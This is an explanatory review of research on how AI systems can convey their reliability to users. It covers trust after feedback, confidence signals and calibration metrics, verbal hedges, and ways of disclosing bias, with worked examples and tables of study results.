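In all of these experiments, people found out how the AI had done. Someone who asks a chatbot about a legal problem may never find out. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested what difference finding out makes, using GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with the chatbot. The researchers had instructed it to argue for a particular answer each time. In the first four conversations it was always right, right half the time,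 or always wrong, depending on the student, and students learned the correct answer after each one. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's original answer.

The students came to agree with the chatbot 95% of the time if it had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. Most still gave in to the always-wrong chatbot although they had noticed the difference, rating it 5.6 out of 7 for how often it said incorrect things, compared with 3.0 for the always-right one. They had felt least sure about the fifth question, which probably made them easier to persuade.

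When the researchers withheld the correct answers in the second experiment, the chatbot's record no longer affected how often people followed its advice. Summarizing their four experiments, Jones and colleagues report that people with feedback followed a helpful chatbot 67% of the time and an unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. In another experiment, people followed the chatbot more often than human advisers (83% against 65%), and a good record raised that rate more for the chatbot than for the humans. These results partly fit the algorithm aversion experiments, in which people also drew stronger conclusions from a machine's performance than from a person's, but they give no sign that people preferred human advice.

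All the students in the first two experiments read that the chatbot "may not always be correct" and that they should think critically, so the effect of this warning is unknown. Even with it, students who got no feedback could not tell a good chatbot from a terrible one. Disclosing the chatbot's actual error rate on similar questions might partly replace the missing feedback, though the modest effects of announced accuracy in Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment suggest it would not do so fully.

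### Does admitting limits early protect trust later?

The idea that openness prepares users for later bad news assumes that they will eventually run into mistakes, that a mistake does more damage when it comes as a surprise, and that a warning reduces the surprise. The second assumption has some support. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study of how people react when language models make things up, 49% of participants said their trust had not changed, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. Some of those who lost the most trust apparently hadn't known such errors happen until the survey showed them one.

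The most direct test involved a human source. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues asked 800 people to read a fictitious statement from a public health authority, which had found no link between a new COVID-19 vaccine and inflammation of the heart muscle. According to Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), an interview with Dries, the statement had four versions. One expressed no uncertainty, one expressed uncertainty without explaining it, and two explained it, either by the small number of people vaccinated so far or by the difficulty of tracking patients. Participants then read new evidence showing that the statement had been wrong.

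The authority lost less trust if it had admitted uncertainty at the start, and explaining the uncertainty did not seem to do harm. The vaccine experiment by Batteux and colleagues had a similar result. Admitting uncertainty early also seems to do the source little harm at the time, judging by the later review by Dries and colleagues.

It isn't clear that an AI system would get the same benefit. The health authority had made a reasonable statement on thin evidence, and its caution made the reversal look like science working as it should when better evidence overturned the statement. When an image classifier mistakes a harmless object for a weapon, an earlier warning that it sometimes fails doesn't make the error more reasonable. The authority was also cautious about one specific claim, while most chatbot disclaimers cover everything the chatbot writes.

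No experiment appears to have tested the idea by giving only some users an honest account of an AI system's limits and then letting all users see it make mistakes. The closest evidence is about confidence scores on single answers. In the betting game, the comparison group's AI was wrong 30% of the time, but its wrong answers came with scores of 55% or less, and these participants bet more as the game went on. Mistakes may therefore do little harm to trust when the system has already marked those answers as doubtful. But the group that lost trust had seen five wrong answers in a row as well as misleading scores, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. Rechkemmer and Yin also mention an earlier experiment in which the expectations designers set before use changed how well people accepted equally accurate models, which supports the first half of the argument.

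### Why a single-session trust score can't settle the question

Suppose that trust in a system starts at 5.0 out of 7 without a disclosure and at 4.6 with one. After users see a serious mistake, it falls to 3.5 in the first group but only to 4.2 in the second. These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern we would expect if the early-admission argument is right. Users who saw the disclosure would report trust 0.4 points lower than the other group right after it, but 0.7 points higher after the mistake. If only some users in each group have seen a mistake, average trust is higher with the disclosure once more than about 36% of them have.

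That share depends on how long people use the system and whether they can check its answers, and a one-off experiment fixes both in advance. Freel and colleagues list their reliance on one-time interactions as a limitation and call for longer studies. Even in a single session, the result can depend on whether participants fill in the questionnaire just after a mistake or after a run of correct answers.

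The disclosure might keep lowering trust indefinitely where users rarely discover mistakes, as with much of the advice people seek from chatbots. Users would then rate a system without the disclosure as more trustworthy because they hadn't found its errors. An experiment that tracked users with and without the disclosure over weeks would still need to record which advice they followed, since the students who rated a chatbot as usually wrong followed its advice anyway.

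## How can an AI system tell that it is unsure, and how should it say so?

Dhuliawala and colleagues made up the confidence scores in their betting game. A real system has to produce its own, and someone has to decide how to show them to users.

### Where a confidence signal comes from

The most direct signal of a model's uncertainty is the probability it assigns to its own output. An LLM builds its reply from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, a developer can read off the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescale them to add up to 100%. For a short answer, the developer can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read off the probability of "true". Some companies don't give outside developers access to these probabilities.

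A token's probability reflects how likely the model was to write it, so a word can score low because a synonym would have fitted as well. The probabilities can also be far too high. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied sessions in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 picked out puzzle pieces that a person had described. The model gave its choices an average probability of 97%, but only 53% were right.

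Developers can correct this with temperature scaling, which divides the raw score of each option by a constant T before turning the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_k exp(s_k / T)

If two options have scores of 5 and 0, the higher one gets a probability of 99% with T = 1 and 73% with T = 5. Poelitz and colleagues needed a T of 16.5, which brought the average probability down to 53%. To find T, a developer needs a set of cases with known answers. Even with the right T, the probabilities were no better at showing which choices were wrong.

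Another signal is agreement among repeated answers. The developer can ask the model the same question ten times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and check how often they match. This works without access to the model's probabilities, but every extra answer takes computing time. It also misses consistent mistakes, since a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it all ten times.

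The developer can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This is easy to do and works with any chatbot, but the model generates the number like any other text, and the result can depend on how the developer words the request. Stated confidence can still be closer to the model's actual accuracy than the raw probabilities are. When Poelitz and colleagues had GPT-4.1 divide 100% among all the available pieces, its average confidence in the piece it chose was 55%, close to its accuracy of 53%.

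Finally, a developer can measure how far a new case lies from the training data. A skin-lesion program that learned only from sharp photographs could flag a blurred one as unfamiliar, even if it assigns a high probability to its diagnosis. This method suits programs with a narrow task and a known set of training examples. It is harder to apply to an LLM, whose training text covers almost every subject. It can also miss cases that are difficult even though they resemble the training data.

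### Calibrated confidence and how to measure it

Whether a designer shows the signal to users or uses it to choose which cases go to a person, the number has to mean something. Written as a formula, confidence is calibrated if, for every level c:

P(right | confidence = c) = c

The usual measure of how far a system falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort the answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in the band:

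ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in band b and N is the total. The table works this out for ten invented answers.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 15 points | 0.4 × 15 = 6 |
| 70% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 20 points | 0.4 × 20 = 8 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 100% | 50 points | 0.2 × 50 = 10 |

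The ECE is 6 + 8 + 10 = 24 percentage points, or 0.24. A perfectly calibrated system would score 0.

The result depends on how the answers are divided into bands. If all ten answers go into one band, average confidence is 74%, accuracy is 70%, and the ECE drops to 0.04, because overconfidence on some answers cancels out underconfidence on others. Small samples also distort the result. If a perfectly calibrated system gives two answers with 50% confidence, half the time it will get both right or both wrong, and either outcome produces a measured gap of 50 points.

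*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out a more basic problem. A system that attaches its overall accuracy to every answer has an ECE of zero. In the example, it would write "70%" beside all ten answers, which doesn't help users decide which ones to check.

Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, often with a statistic called AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The ten answers form 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in six pairs, equal confidence in seven and lower confidence in eight, so the AUROC is (6 + 3.5) / 21 = 0.45.

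The Brier score reflects both properties and does not require sorting answers into bands. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower score is better. The ten answers score 0.25, the same as the system would get by stating 50% every time.

### How well calibrated are the models of 2026?

How well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy varies a lot between models and tasks. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) asked models from six companies 41 questions about a synthetic collection of financial documents, three times each, and had them rate their confidence in every answer from 0 to 100. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had only the relevant documents, it gave a confidence of at least 90 on all 123 answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but it got 82.9% right.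 Anthropic's Fable 5 gave 90 or more on 97 answers, with an average of 94.5%, and got 94.8% of those right. On 20 answers just below that level, its confidence averaged 86%, but it got only 65% right.

For these bands, the formula gives an ECE of about 0.05 for Fable 5 and 0.16 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents to search through, the figures rose to about 0.10 and 0.19. Some of this apparent overconfidence comes from the automatic grader, which marked correct answers wrong if they used an unexpected format. Both companies have since released newer models.

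Calibration can be much worse on other subjects. *MSQA* (2026) tested models on culture-specific questions and found that most were right 20–50% of the time when they reported over 90% confidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had one of the lowest ECEs, at 0.34, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model overall, scored 0.39. A user who had learned to rely on a chatbot's confidence in another field would have been badly misled by it here.

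ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared 15 models on 200 four-option questions. Some were unanswerable without having been there, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The best two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had Brier scores of 0.103. Guessing at random with 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, although it was newer than some Google models that did better.

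In every product family tested, the larger model had the better Brier score. A company that switches its chatbot to a smaller, cheaper model could therefore lose calibration without a change in how the answers look. The comparison with people is weak because it rests on one volunteer, who scored 0.105 with internet access and a minute per question.

Models can also be poor at predicting what they will manage to do. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of settling, and to estimate that chance for each. On the 87 that turned out to be open and clearly stated, its average estimate was 62%. It solved nine, or 10%. The ECE was 0.51, which the formula reproduces from the five bands in the paper:

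| Estimated chance | Conjectures | Average estimate | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The estimates were still useful for choosing what to try. Their AUROC was 0.71, and the model solved four of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more, compared with five of the other 70. The test included only problems that the model rated highly, which probably made it look more overconfident than it would on a random set, because those problems are more likely to be ones whose difficulty it underestimated.

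### The gap between the model's confidence and the reader's

A good internal signal doesn't help users if the reply doesn't convey it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the signal reaches users. Its 301 participants each read 40 questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, all much older than the models above, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. They did not see the model's own probabilities.

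The researchers define the calibration gap as the difference in calibration between the model's probabilities and readers' estimates. In every experiment with ordinary explanations, readers had a much higher expected calibration error (ECE) than the model. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because readers overestimated the models' accuracy. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, readers' ECE was about 0.29, and no lower among people who considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic.

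There was also a discrimination gap between the models' internal probabilities and the readers' estimates. The internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, while the readers' estimates scored only 0.59 to 0.60. The explanations sounded much the same whether the answer was right or wrong.

Steyvers and colleagues then changed the explanations to begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Each explanation was long (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short (24 to 34 words), or just the phrase and the answer (nine words). For all three models, readers' confidence rose with each increase in the certainty of the wording. It also rose with length, but longer explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones (the AUROC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the phrase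 and answer alone).

To estimate the effect of honest wording, the researchers kept only the ratings in which the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" on a low-probability answer. Both gaps narrowed for all three models. This was a simulation on existing data, so no participant spent a whole session with a system that hedged this way. Over a whole session, people might learn to read such a system better or start ignoring it.

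The readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Readers agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most readers were not experts in the subjects, so recognizing a doubtful answer did not help them find a better one.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why explanations sound surer than the model's probabilities warrant. One is that developers train models on people's preferences, and people prefer detailed explanations. The other is that once a model has written an answer, text supporting that answer is the most likely to follow.

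### "I'm not sure, but…"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested whether hedges change what people do. They asked 404 people in the US to answer eight yes/no medical questions using any resources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers attributed to a fictional search engine. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in 2023, and four of the eight were wrong.

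One group saw the answers without hedges. For a second group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for a third, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong. An asterisk in the table marks a statistically significant difference from the group without hedges.

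| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the system | 80.9% | 74.8%* | 77.6% | 58.4%* |
| Confidence in the system's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66* | 3.80 | – |
| Accuracy | 63.9% | 72.8%* | 67.9% | 74.2%* |
| Accuracy when the system was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Accuracy when the system was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

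First-person hedges made people agree with the system less, lowered their confidence and raised their accuracy. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects in the same direction, none statistically significant. The gain in accuracy came from the questions the system got wrong, although that breakdown was exploratory. Even with the hedges, people accepted more than half of the wrong answers. People without the AI did best, mainly because this system was so bad.

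The first-person hedges did not significantly change how trustworthy people thought the system was (3.86 out of 5, compared with 3.90 without hedges), but they lowered people's willingness to use it from 3.25 to 2.91. That is a drawback for a company that wants people to keep using its product.

Hedges placed at random can't point to errors, so they seem to have helped by prompting people to check answers in general. In the first-person group, people said they had searched the internet themselves for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others, while their accuracy was nearly the same on both (76% and 74%). When a system is wrong half the time, almost any extra checking helps. With a much more accurate system, random hedges could do harm, like the general warning in the 100-case example. Results from the impersonal group hint at this, as people were right on about 95% of the system's correct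 answers when there was no hedge and 83% when there was one.

Later experiments support the effect on confidence more clearly than the effect on accuracy. Readers in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues also lost confidence when the wording was less certain, but they had little knowledge of their own to rely on. Poelitz and colleagues say the experiment by Kim and colleagues showed no gain in accuracy. That matches the comparison of hedged and unhedged answers within a group, but the main comparison, between people who saw first-person hedges and people who saw none, did show a gain.

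### Words, numbers and marked passages

Verbal hedges are easy to read but vague. A number is precise, but it may mean little to someone who doesn't know where it came from. Marking a passage can show which part of an answer is uncertain. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) adapted the medical task to compare scores at three levels of detail. Their 192 participants, nearly all graduates, read the same answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. They could follow the links in each answer or search the web.

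One group saw no scores. Another saw one score for the whole answer, shown as a bar. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. A fourth saw the words to which the model had assigned low probability highlighted in red, with darker red for less probable words. Asterisks again mark significant differences from the group with no scores.

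| Scores shown | Agreement with the AI | Accuracy | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One per answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09* |
| One per reasoning step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96* |
| One per word | 73.0%* | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the displays improved accuracy. Highlighting individual words made people agree with the AI more often, though it was meant to show them where to be careful. When only some words are red, people may assume the rest of the answer has been checked. Some participants found the highlights helpful for deciding what to verify, and others called them "visual noise".

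The diagram of reasoning steps reduced checking. People who saw it clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group with no scores, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram instead of checking other sources. If so, these people were relying on the model's own scores to decide whether to trust the model.

The experiment can't show that the level of detail itself caused these effects, because the displays also differed in visual design and in the source of their scores. The scores for words came from the model's output probabilities, and the others came from its stated confidence. The researchers also left the scores uncalibrated, as a typical product might. The group with no scores already checked a lot, perhaps because many of them had run into AI mistakes before, so there was less room for improvement.

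None of these experiments compared words with numbers directly. Together, they suggest that first-person words change behavior more than a single score does. The scores in Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment also did not make people follow the advice more. Numbers seem to lower trust less than words do, at least in official statistics, where Kerr and colleagues found that a range lowered trust less than a vague sentence did.

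### Doubt about what the user means

A system can also be unsure what the user is asking for, which the user can often clarify in a few words. In the puzzle that Poelitz and colleagues studied, a person sees a target pattern and tells the AI which of 24 similar pieces to place. "The pink spiral piece" may describe two of them, but the AI seldom asked which one the person meant. When the researchers replayed recorded turns, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of them, GPT-5 on 16.7% and GPT-5.5 on 6.2%.

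The models' own uncertainty was a poor guide to when they should ask. The researchers measured it by entropy, which is zero when a model puts all its probability on one piece and highest when it spreads that probability evenly. Vaguer instructions raised both errors and entropy. Adding look-alike pieces instead raised errors from 19% to 50% but barely changed entropy. The model often switched its top choice to a look-alike and gave it nearly as much probability as it had given the original piece.

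Next, 210 people in the UK saw recorded exchanges without the puzzle board and said what they would do after each of the AI's replies. About 36% of the AI's moves were right. One group saw the AI's original messages, and the others saw extra information.

| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Exact description of the chosen piece added | 79% | 57% |
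| Description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges where the model's entropy was high | 60% | 50% |
| Original message, with the board visible | 65% | 30% |

With the original messages, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones. Hedges on wrong moves helped about as much as seeing the board, but placing them there required knowing the answers. A real system would have to rely on something like entropy. Hedges placed by entropy fell on 42 moves, of which 29 (69%) were wrong. This is hardly better than picking at random, since about 64% of all the moves were wrong. Hedges on the other 13 moves, which were right, lowered acceptance to 49%, compared with 87% among people who saw only the description.

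People who saw only the plain description, which needs no confidence signal, told right moves from wrong ones at least as well as people who also saw the entropy-based hedges. When the signal is weak, a designer may do better to have the system state exactly what it did ("I placed the pink piece with two spirals") and let the user spot the mistake. This works only when the user knows what the right result looks like, as the person in the puzzle did. Participants judged recordings and did not work with the AI themselves, so the study can't show how often they would have repaired a mistake.

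### Do hedges mean the same thing to everyone?

One objection to verbal hedges is that they imitate human modesty. People say "I'm not sure" out of politeness, caution or doubt, and a reader may interpret a program's hedge in any of these ways. Kim and colleagues asked their participants why the system had expressed uncertainty. Of the 186 people who had seen hedges, 102 thought that it had been unable to answer the particular question, and ten thought that the question was hard. A few thought that it wanted to seem more human, protect its credibility or avoid liability. Someone who thinks a hedge is only there to avoid liability has little reason to check the answer.

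The wording also affected what people thought caused the uncertainty. About 21% of people who saw first-person hedges blamed the system's own limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal hedges. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question. This may partly explain why the first-person hedges had more effect.

However, most participants interpreted the hedges in a way that would encourage checking, and the first-person hedges did not make the system seem more human (3.00 out of 5, compared with 3.07 without hedges). Numbers can also be misread. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, some participants complained that they didn't understand how the scores were produced, or noticed that the scores did not match the quality of the answers.

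Steyvers and colleagues showed that, on average, people rank "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" in the right order, but two readers who agree on the order can still attach very different probabilities to the same phrase. If a doctor takes "somewhat sure" to mean 60% and a patient takes it to mean 85%, they will act differently on the same reply. Adding a calibrated number would remove much of that difference, and adding a reason, such as "two pieces match your description", would make the hedge harder to mistake for politeness. None of these experiments tested a hedge combined with either a number or a reason.

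Kim and colleagues also warn that first-person wording may strengthen any message. If "I'm not sure" makes people more careful, "I'm certain" may make them less careful, including when the system is wrong.

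## How can a system tell users that it may be biased?

A system is biased when it errs more often, or in a more harmful direction, for some kinds of people or cases than for others. Users can't see this pattern in a single answer, or in the confidence score or hedge attached to it. A system can be biased even if all its confidence scores are accurate.

### Why a confidence score can't show bias

Suppose a program advises a bank on 200 loan applicants, 100 from each of two groups. In each group, 50 would repay the loan and 50 would not.

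| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, but the program rejects them | 2 of 50 (4%) | 8 of 50 (16%) |
| Would not repay, but the program approves them | 8 of 50 (16%) | 2 of 50 (4%) |
| Correct decisions | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |

The program could put "90% confident" beside all 200 decisions and be perfectly calibrated, both overall and within each group. It would still reject good applicants from group B four times as often as good applicants from group A.

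Uncertainty and bias also call for different responses. A user who sees a low confidence score can check that case or pass it to someone else, but one who learns of a bias has to be careful with every answer of the affected kind, including those given with high confidence.

Fairness also has several definitions. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ones. Demographic parity requires similar outcomes for every group, and equality of opportunity requires similar outcomes for qualified people in each group. The loan program fails both, since it approves 56 people from group A and 44 from group B. Other systems meet one definition and fail the other, so a label such as "tested for fairness" means little unless it states which definition was used.

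### Do people adopt an AI's bias?

People screening job applicants can adopt an AI's bias almost completely. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen résumés for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white, and two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. These four were about equally qualified, while the fifth was clearly unqualified. The first round had no AI advice. In the other three, a simulated AI recommended white and non-white candidates equally, moderately favored one group, or recommended only one group. The researchers based the moderate preference on tests of real language models.

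The table gives the results for high-status, well-paid jobs.

| AI's recommendations | Share favoring white candidates | Chance that participants picked mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately pro-white | 74% | 75% |
| Only white | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately pro-non-white | 26% | 25% |
| Only non-white | 0% | 9% |

A low opinion of the AI did little to protect people from its influence. Participants who rated its advice as poor were still about 45% less likely to pick mostly white candidates for these jobs when the AI recommended only non-white ones.

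The design made the bias easy to adopt. The four main candidates were about equally good, so following the advice never meant choosing a clearly worse person. Each participant also saw only two biased rounds, which gave them little chance to notice a pattern.

The researchers did not warn participants that the AI might be biased, so the experiment can't show whether a warning would have helped. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) interprets the 90% figure as a sign that people can recognize severe bias, but that their awareness is too weak to cancel it. That is a guess, because the survey questions were about the quality and importance of the advice, not about bias.

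About half the participants took an implicit association test before screening. It measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status, and some workplaces use similar tests in bias training. People who took it first were up to 13% more likely to pick candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. The test draws attention to the user's own associations rather than the AI's.

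People don't always follow biased advice. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied professionals who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from a fair or a biased AI. The 1,400 participants, in Italy and Germany, largely ignored the advice, according to EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024). Experienced professionals may be harder to sway than people recruited online. But ignoring a biased AI doesn't make decisions fair, because people have their own biases.

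### Can a warning stop people from adopting the bias?

The most detailed evidence comes from three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). Participants played clinicians who classified tissue samples as affected or unaffected by a fictional disease, depending on whether a sample had more dark or more light cells. People can judge this almost perfectly on their own.

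An AI suggested a label for each of the first 60 samples. It mislabeled ten, all with 40% dark cells in the first experiment and 60% in the other two. The researchers then told participants that the AI was disconnected and had them classify 25 more samples alone, to test whether they had acquired its bias and would keep making the same mistake.

The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample that the AI always got wrong.

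| Experiment | What participants read about the AI | Errors with the AI | Errors after it was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| | No accuracy information | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people) | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 14% |
| | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 people) | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 15% |
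| | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | Same warning, but no AI in either phase | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, people who read that 20% of the advice was wrong made less than half as many of these errors as people who read nothing about accuracy. Vicente and Matute conclude that designers should state the error rate instead of the accuracy. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups was not statistically significant. After the AI was removed, the three groups did not differ significantly.

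People who had no accuracy information gave the closest estimate of the AI's error rate (22%, when the true rate was 17%), but they also followed its bad advice the most.

The general warning cut errors by roughly half in both phases of the second experiment. The third experiment repeated the second with an extra group that had no AI. This time, the warning barely helped while the AI was on. The AI added 31 percentage points of error for people without the warning and 28 for people with it.

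After the AI was removed, having used it still added 18 points for people who had not seen the warning and nine for people who had. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the bias that remained, because only the unwarned group still differed significantly from the group without AI. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the benefit is uncertain.

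The warnings also did not stop people from applying the bias to new cases. In the second phase, some samples had equal numbers of dark and light cells. In the second experiment, people classified these samples in the direction of the AI's bias 59% of the time with the warning and 66% without it, but the difference was not significant.

The warning reduced trust in the system only slightly. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI rated their trust in medical AI at 6.24 out of 9 with the warning and 6.31 without it. In the first experiment, people who received accuracy information did about as well as the others on the samples the AI got right. That may not hold for harder tasks, because these participants could check every answer by looking at the sample, whereas a loan officer, for example, can't see whether an applicant will repay.

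### Warnings in court and in hiring

Warnings have had weaker effects on harder decisions. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allows judges to use machine risk scores only with written warnings, including one that studies have raised doubts about whether the scores rate minority offenders as too risky. Max Planck Law's *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* describes a test of these warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience, who judged 50 past cases. The warnings changed people's confidence and their estimates of how likely defendants were to reoffend, but not their bail decisions. Using plainer language or adding that the predictions had low accuracy made no real difference.

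Strong graphic warnings made people follow the advice less when the researchers combined them with feedback and payment for correct answers. But people then rejected the advice more when it was closer to the truth.

Hiring experiments that explained an AI's flaws have had similarly disappointing results. *The application of AI in digital HRM* (Malin, Fleiß and colleagues, 2024) found that neither explaining the AI's possible shortcomings nor stressing users' responsibility for their decisions changed how strongly the quality of those decisions depended on how much of the applicant information users searched. Vicente and Matute also cite *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) among the studies in which telling people about errors did not reliably stop them from following bad advice.

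### Where to put the message

Developers can disclose bias in at least four places. The examples in the table refer to the invented loan program.

| Place | Example | Who is likely to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | "The training data include few applicants from group B." | Developers and buyers |
| Notice before use | "This program can be biased." | Every user, once |
| Flag on a case | "The program wrongly rejects more applicants from group B," beside a rejection | The person deciding, at that moment |
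| Error rates by group | The table with 4% and 16% | Auditors and managers, unless the program shows it to users |

The best-known form of documentation is the model card, a short document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its uses, performance and limits. Zhou and colleagues cite a finding that only 17.4% of the model cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, filled in the section on bias, risks and limitations. Even when a card covers bias, a recruiter who uses software built on the model may never see it.

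Even a complete card may describe a test that differs from the system's actual use. *BiasLab* (2026), which measures how LLMs respond to statements about workplace topics, cautions that its results do not describe how a model behaves in a hiring process. Every model it tested also favored using AI in hiring, so employers shouldn't rely on a chatbot's opinion about whether to do so.

Notices shown before use reach more people, but the experiments on tissue samples and bail decisions suggest that their effects are unreliable. A flag on an individual case reaches people when they need it. Daish and colleagues tested such a flag with 48 people who decided whether to grant parole, using profiles based on real defendants. Participants decided eight cases alone, 16 with a simulated AI's advice, and 32 with the advice plus a chart of the AI's racial bias. The chart showed the size and direction of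 the bias and how much each feature, such as prior crimes, contributed to it.

The chart did not significantly reduce how often people agreed with the AI (57%, compared with 59% without it), but it lowered the tool's usability score from 73 to 65 out of 100. When asked about the charts, participants correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time.

Daish and colleagues nevertheless report that the chart made people's decisions fairer. They measured how much each person's accuracy differed between Black and white parole candidates. The average gap was 27 percentage points when people decided alone, 17 with the AI and 11 with the chart.

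But a person who judges both groups equally well will still show a gap by luck, and fewer decisions make that gap larger. For someone who is right 60% of the time, as these participants were, luck alone would produce average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points with eight, 16 and 32 decisions. Daish and colleagues say a simulation they ran beforehand ruled out this problem, but the gaps they observed are too close to these figures to credit the chart with the improvement.

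What the message says seems to matter, as well as where it appears. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) compared models that used a protected feature, such as sex, with models that used a proxy for one. Disclosing the model's bias alone had no significant effect on people's accuracy, false positives or false negatives. For the models that used a proxy, also disclosing how it correlated with the protected feature raised false positives by about six percentage points and lowered accuracy by about two. People evidently changed their decisions when they learned about the correlation, but overall error rates aren't enough to tell whether those decisions became fairer.

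### Does a warning just shift the blame?

A critic could say that a bias warning protects the developer more than the person affected by the decision. Once the user has seen the warning, the developer can blame the user for any unfair outcome, even if the user had no way to prevent it. Vicente and Matute warn that unfounded assumptions about people's ability to oversee AI can reduce the accountability of developers, companies and governments. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules requiring a human in the loop aren't enough because people can't adequately identify and correct an AI's bias.

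The loan example shows that bias can be hard to correct even with exact figures. Suppose a loan officer learns that the program wrongly rejects 16% of good applicants from group B. It rejected 56 people from that group, eight of them wrongly, but she doesn't know which eight. If she approves rejected applicants at random, only one in seven will repay. To do better, she needs evidence that the program lacks, such as recent payslips, as well as time to review it and permission to overturn the decision. Overrides can introduce bias too, since judges do not use them evenly across groups.

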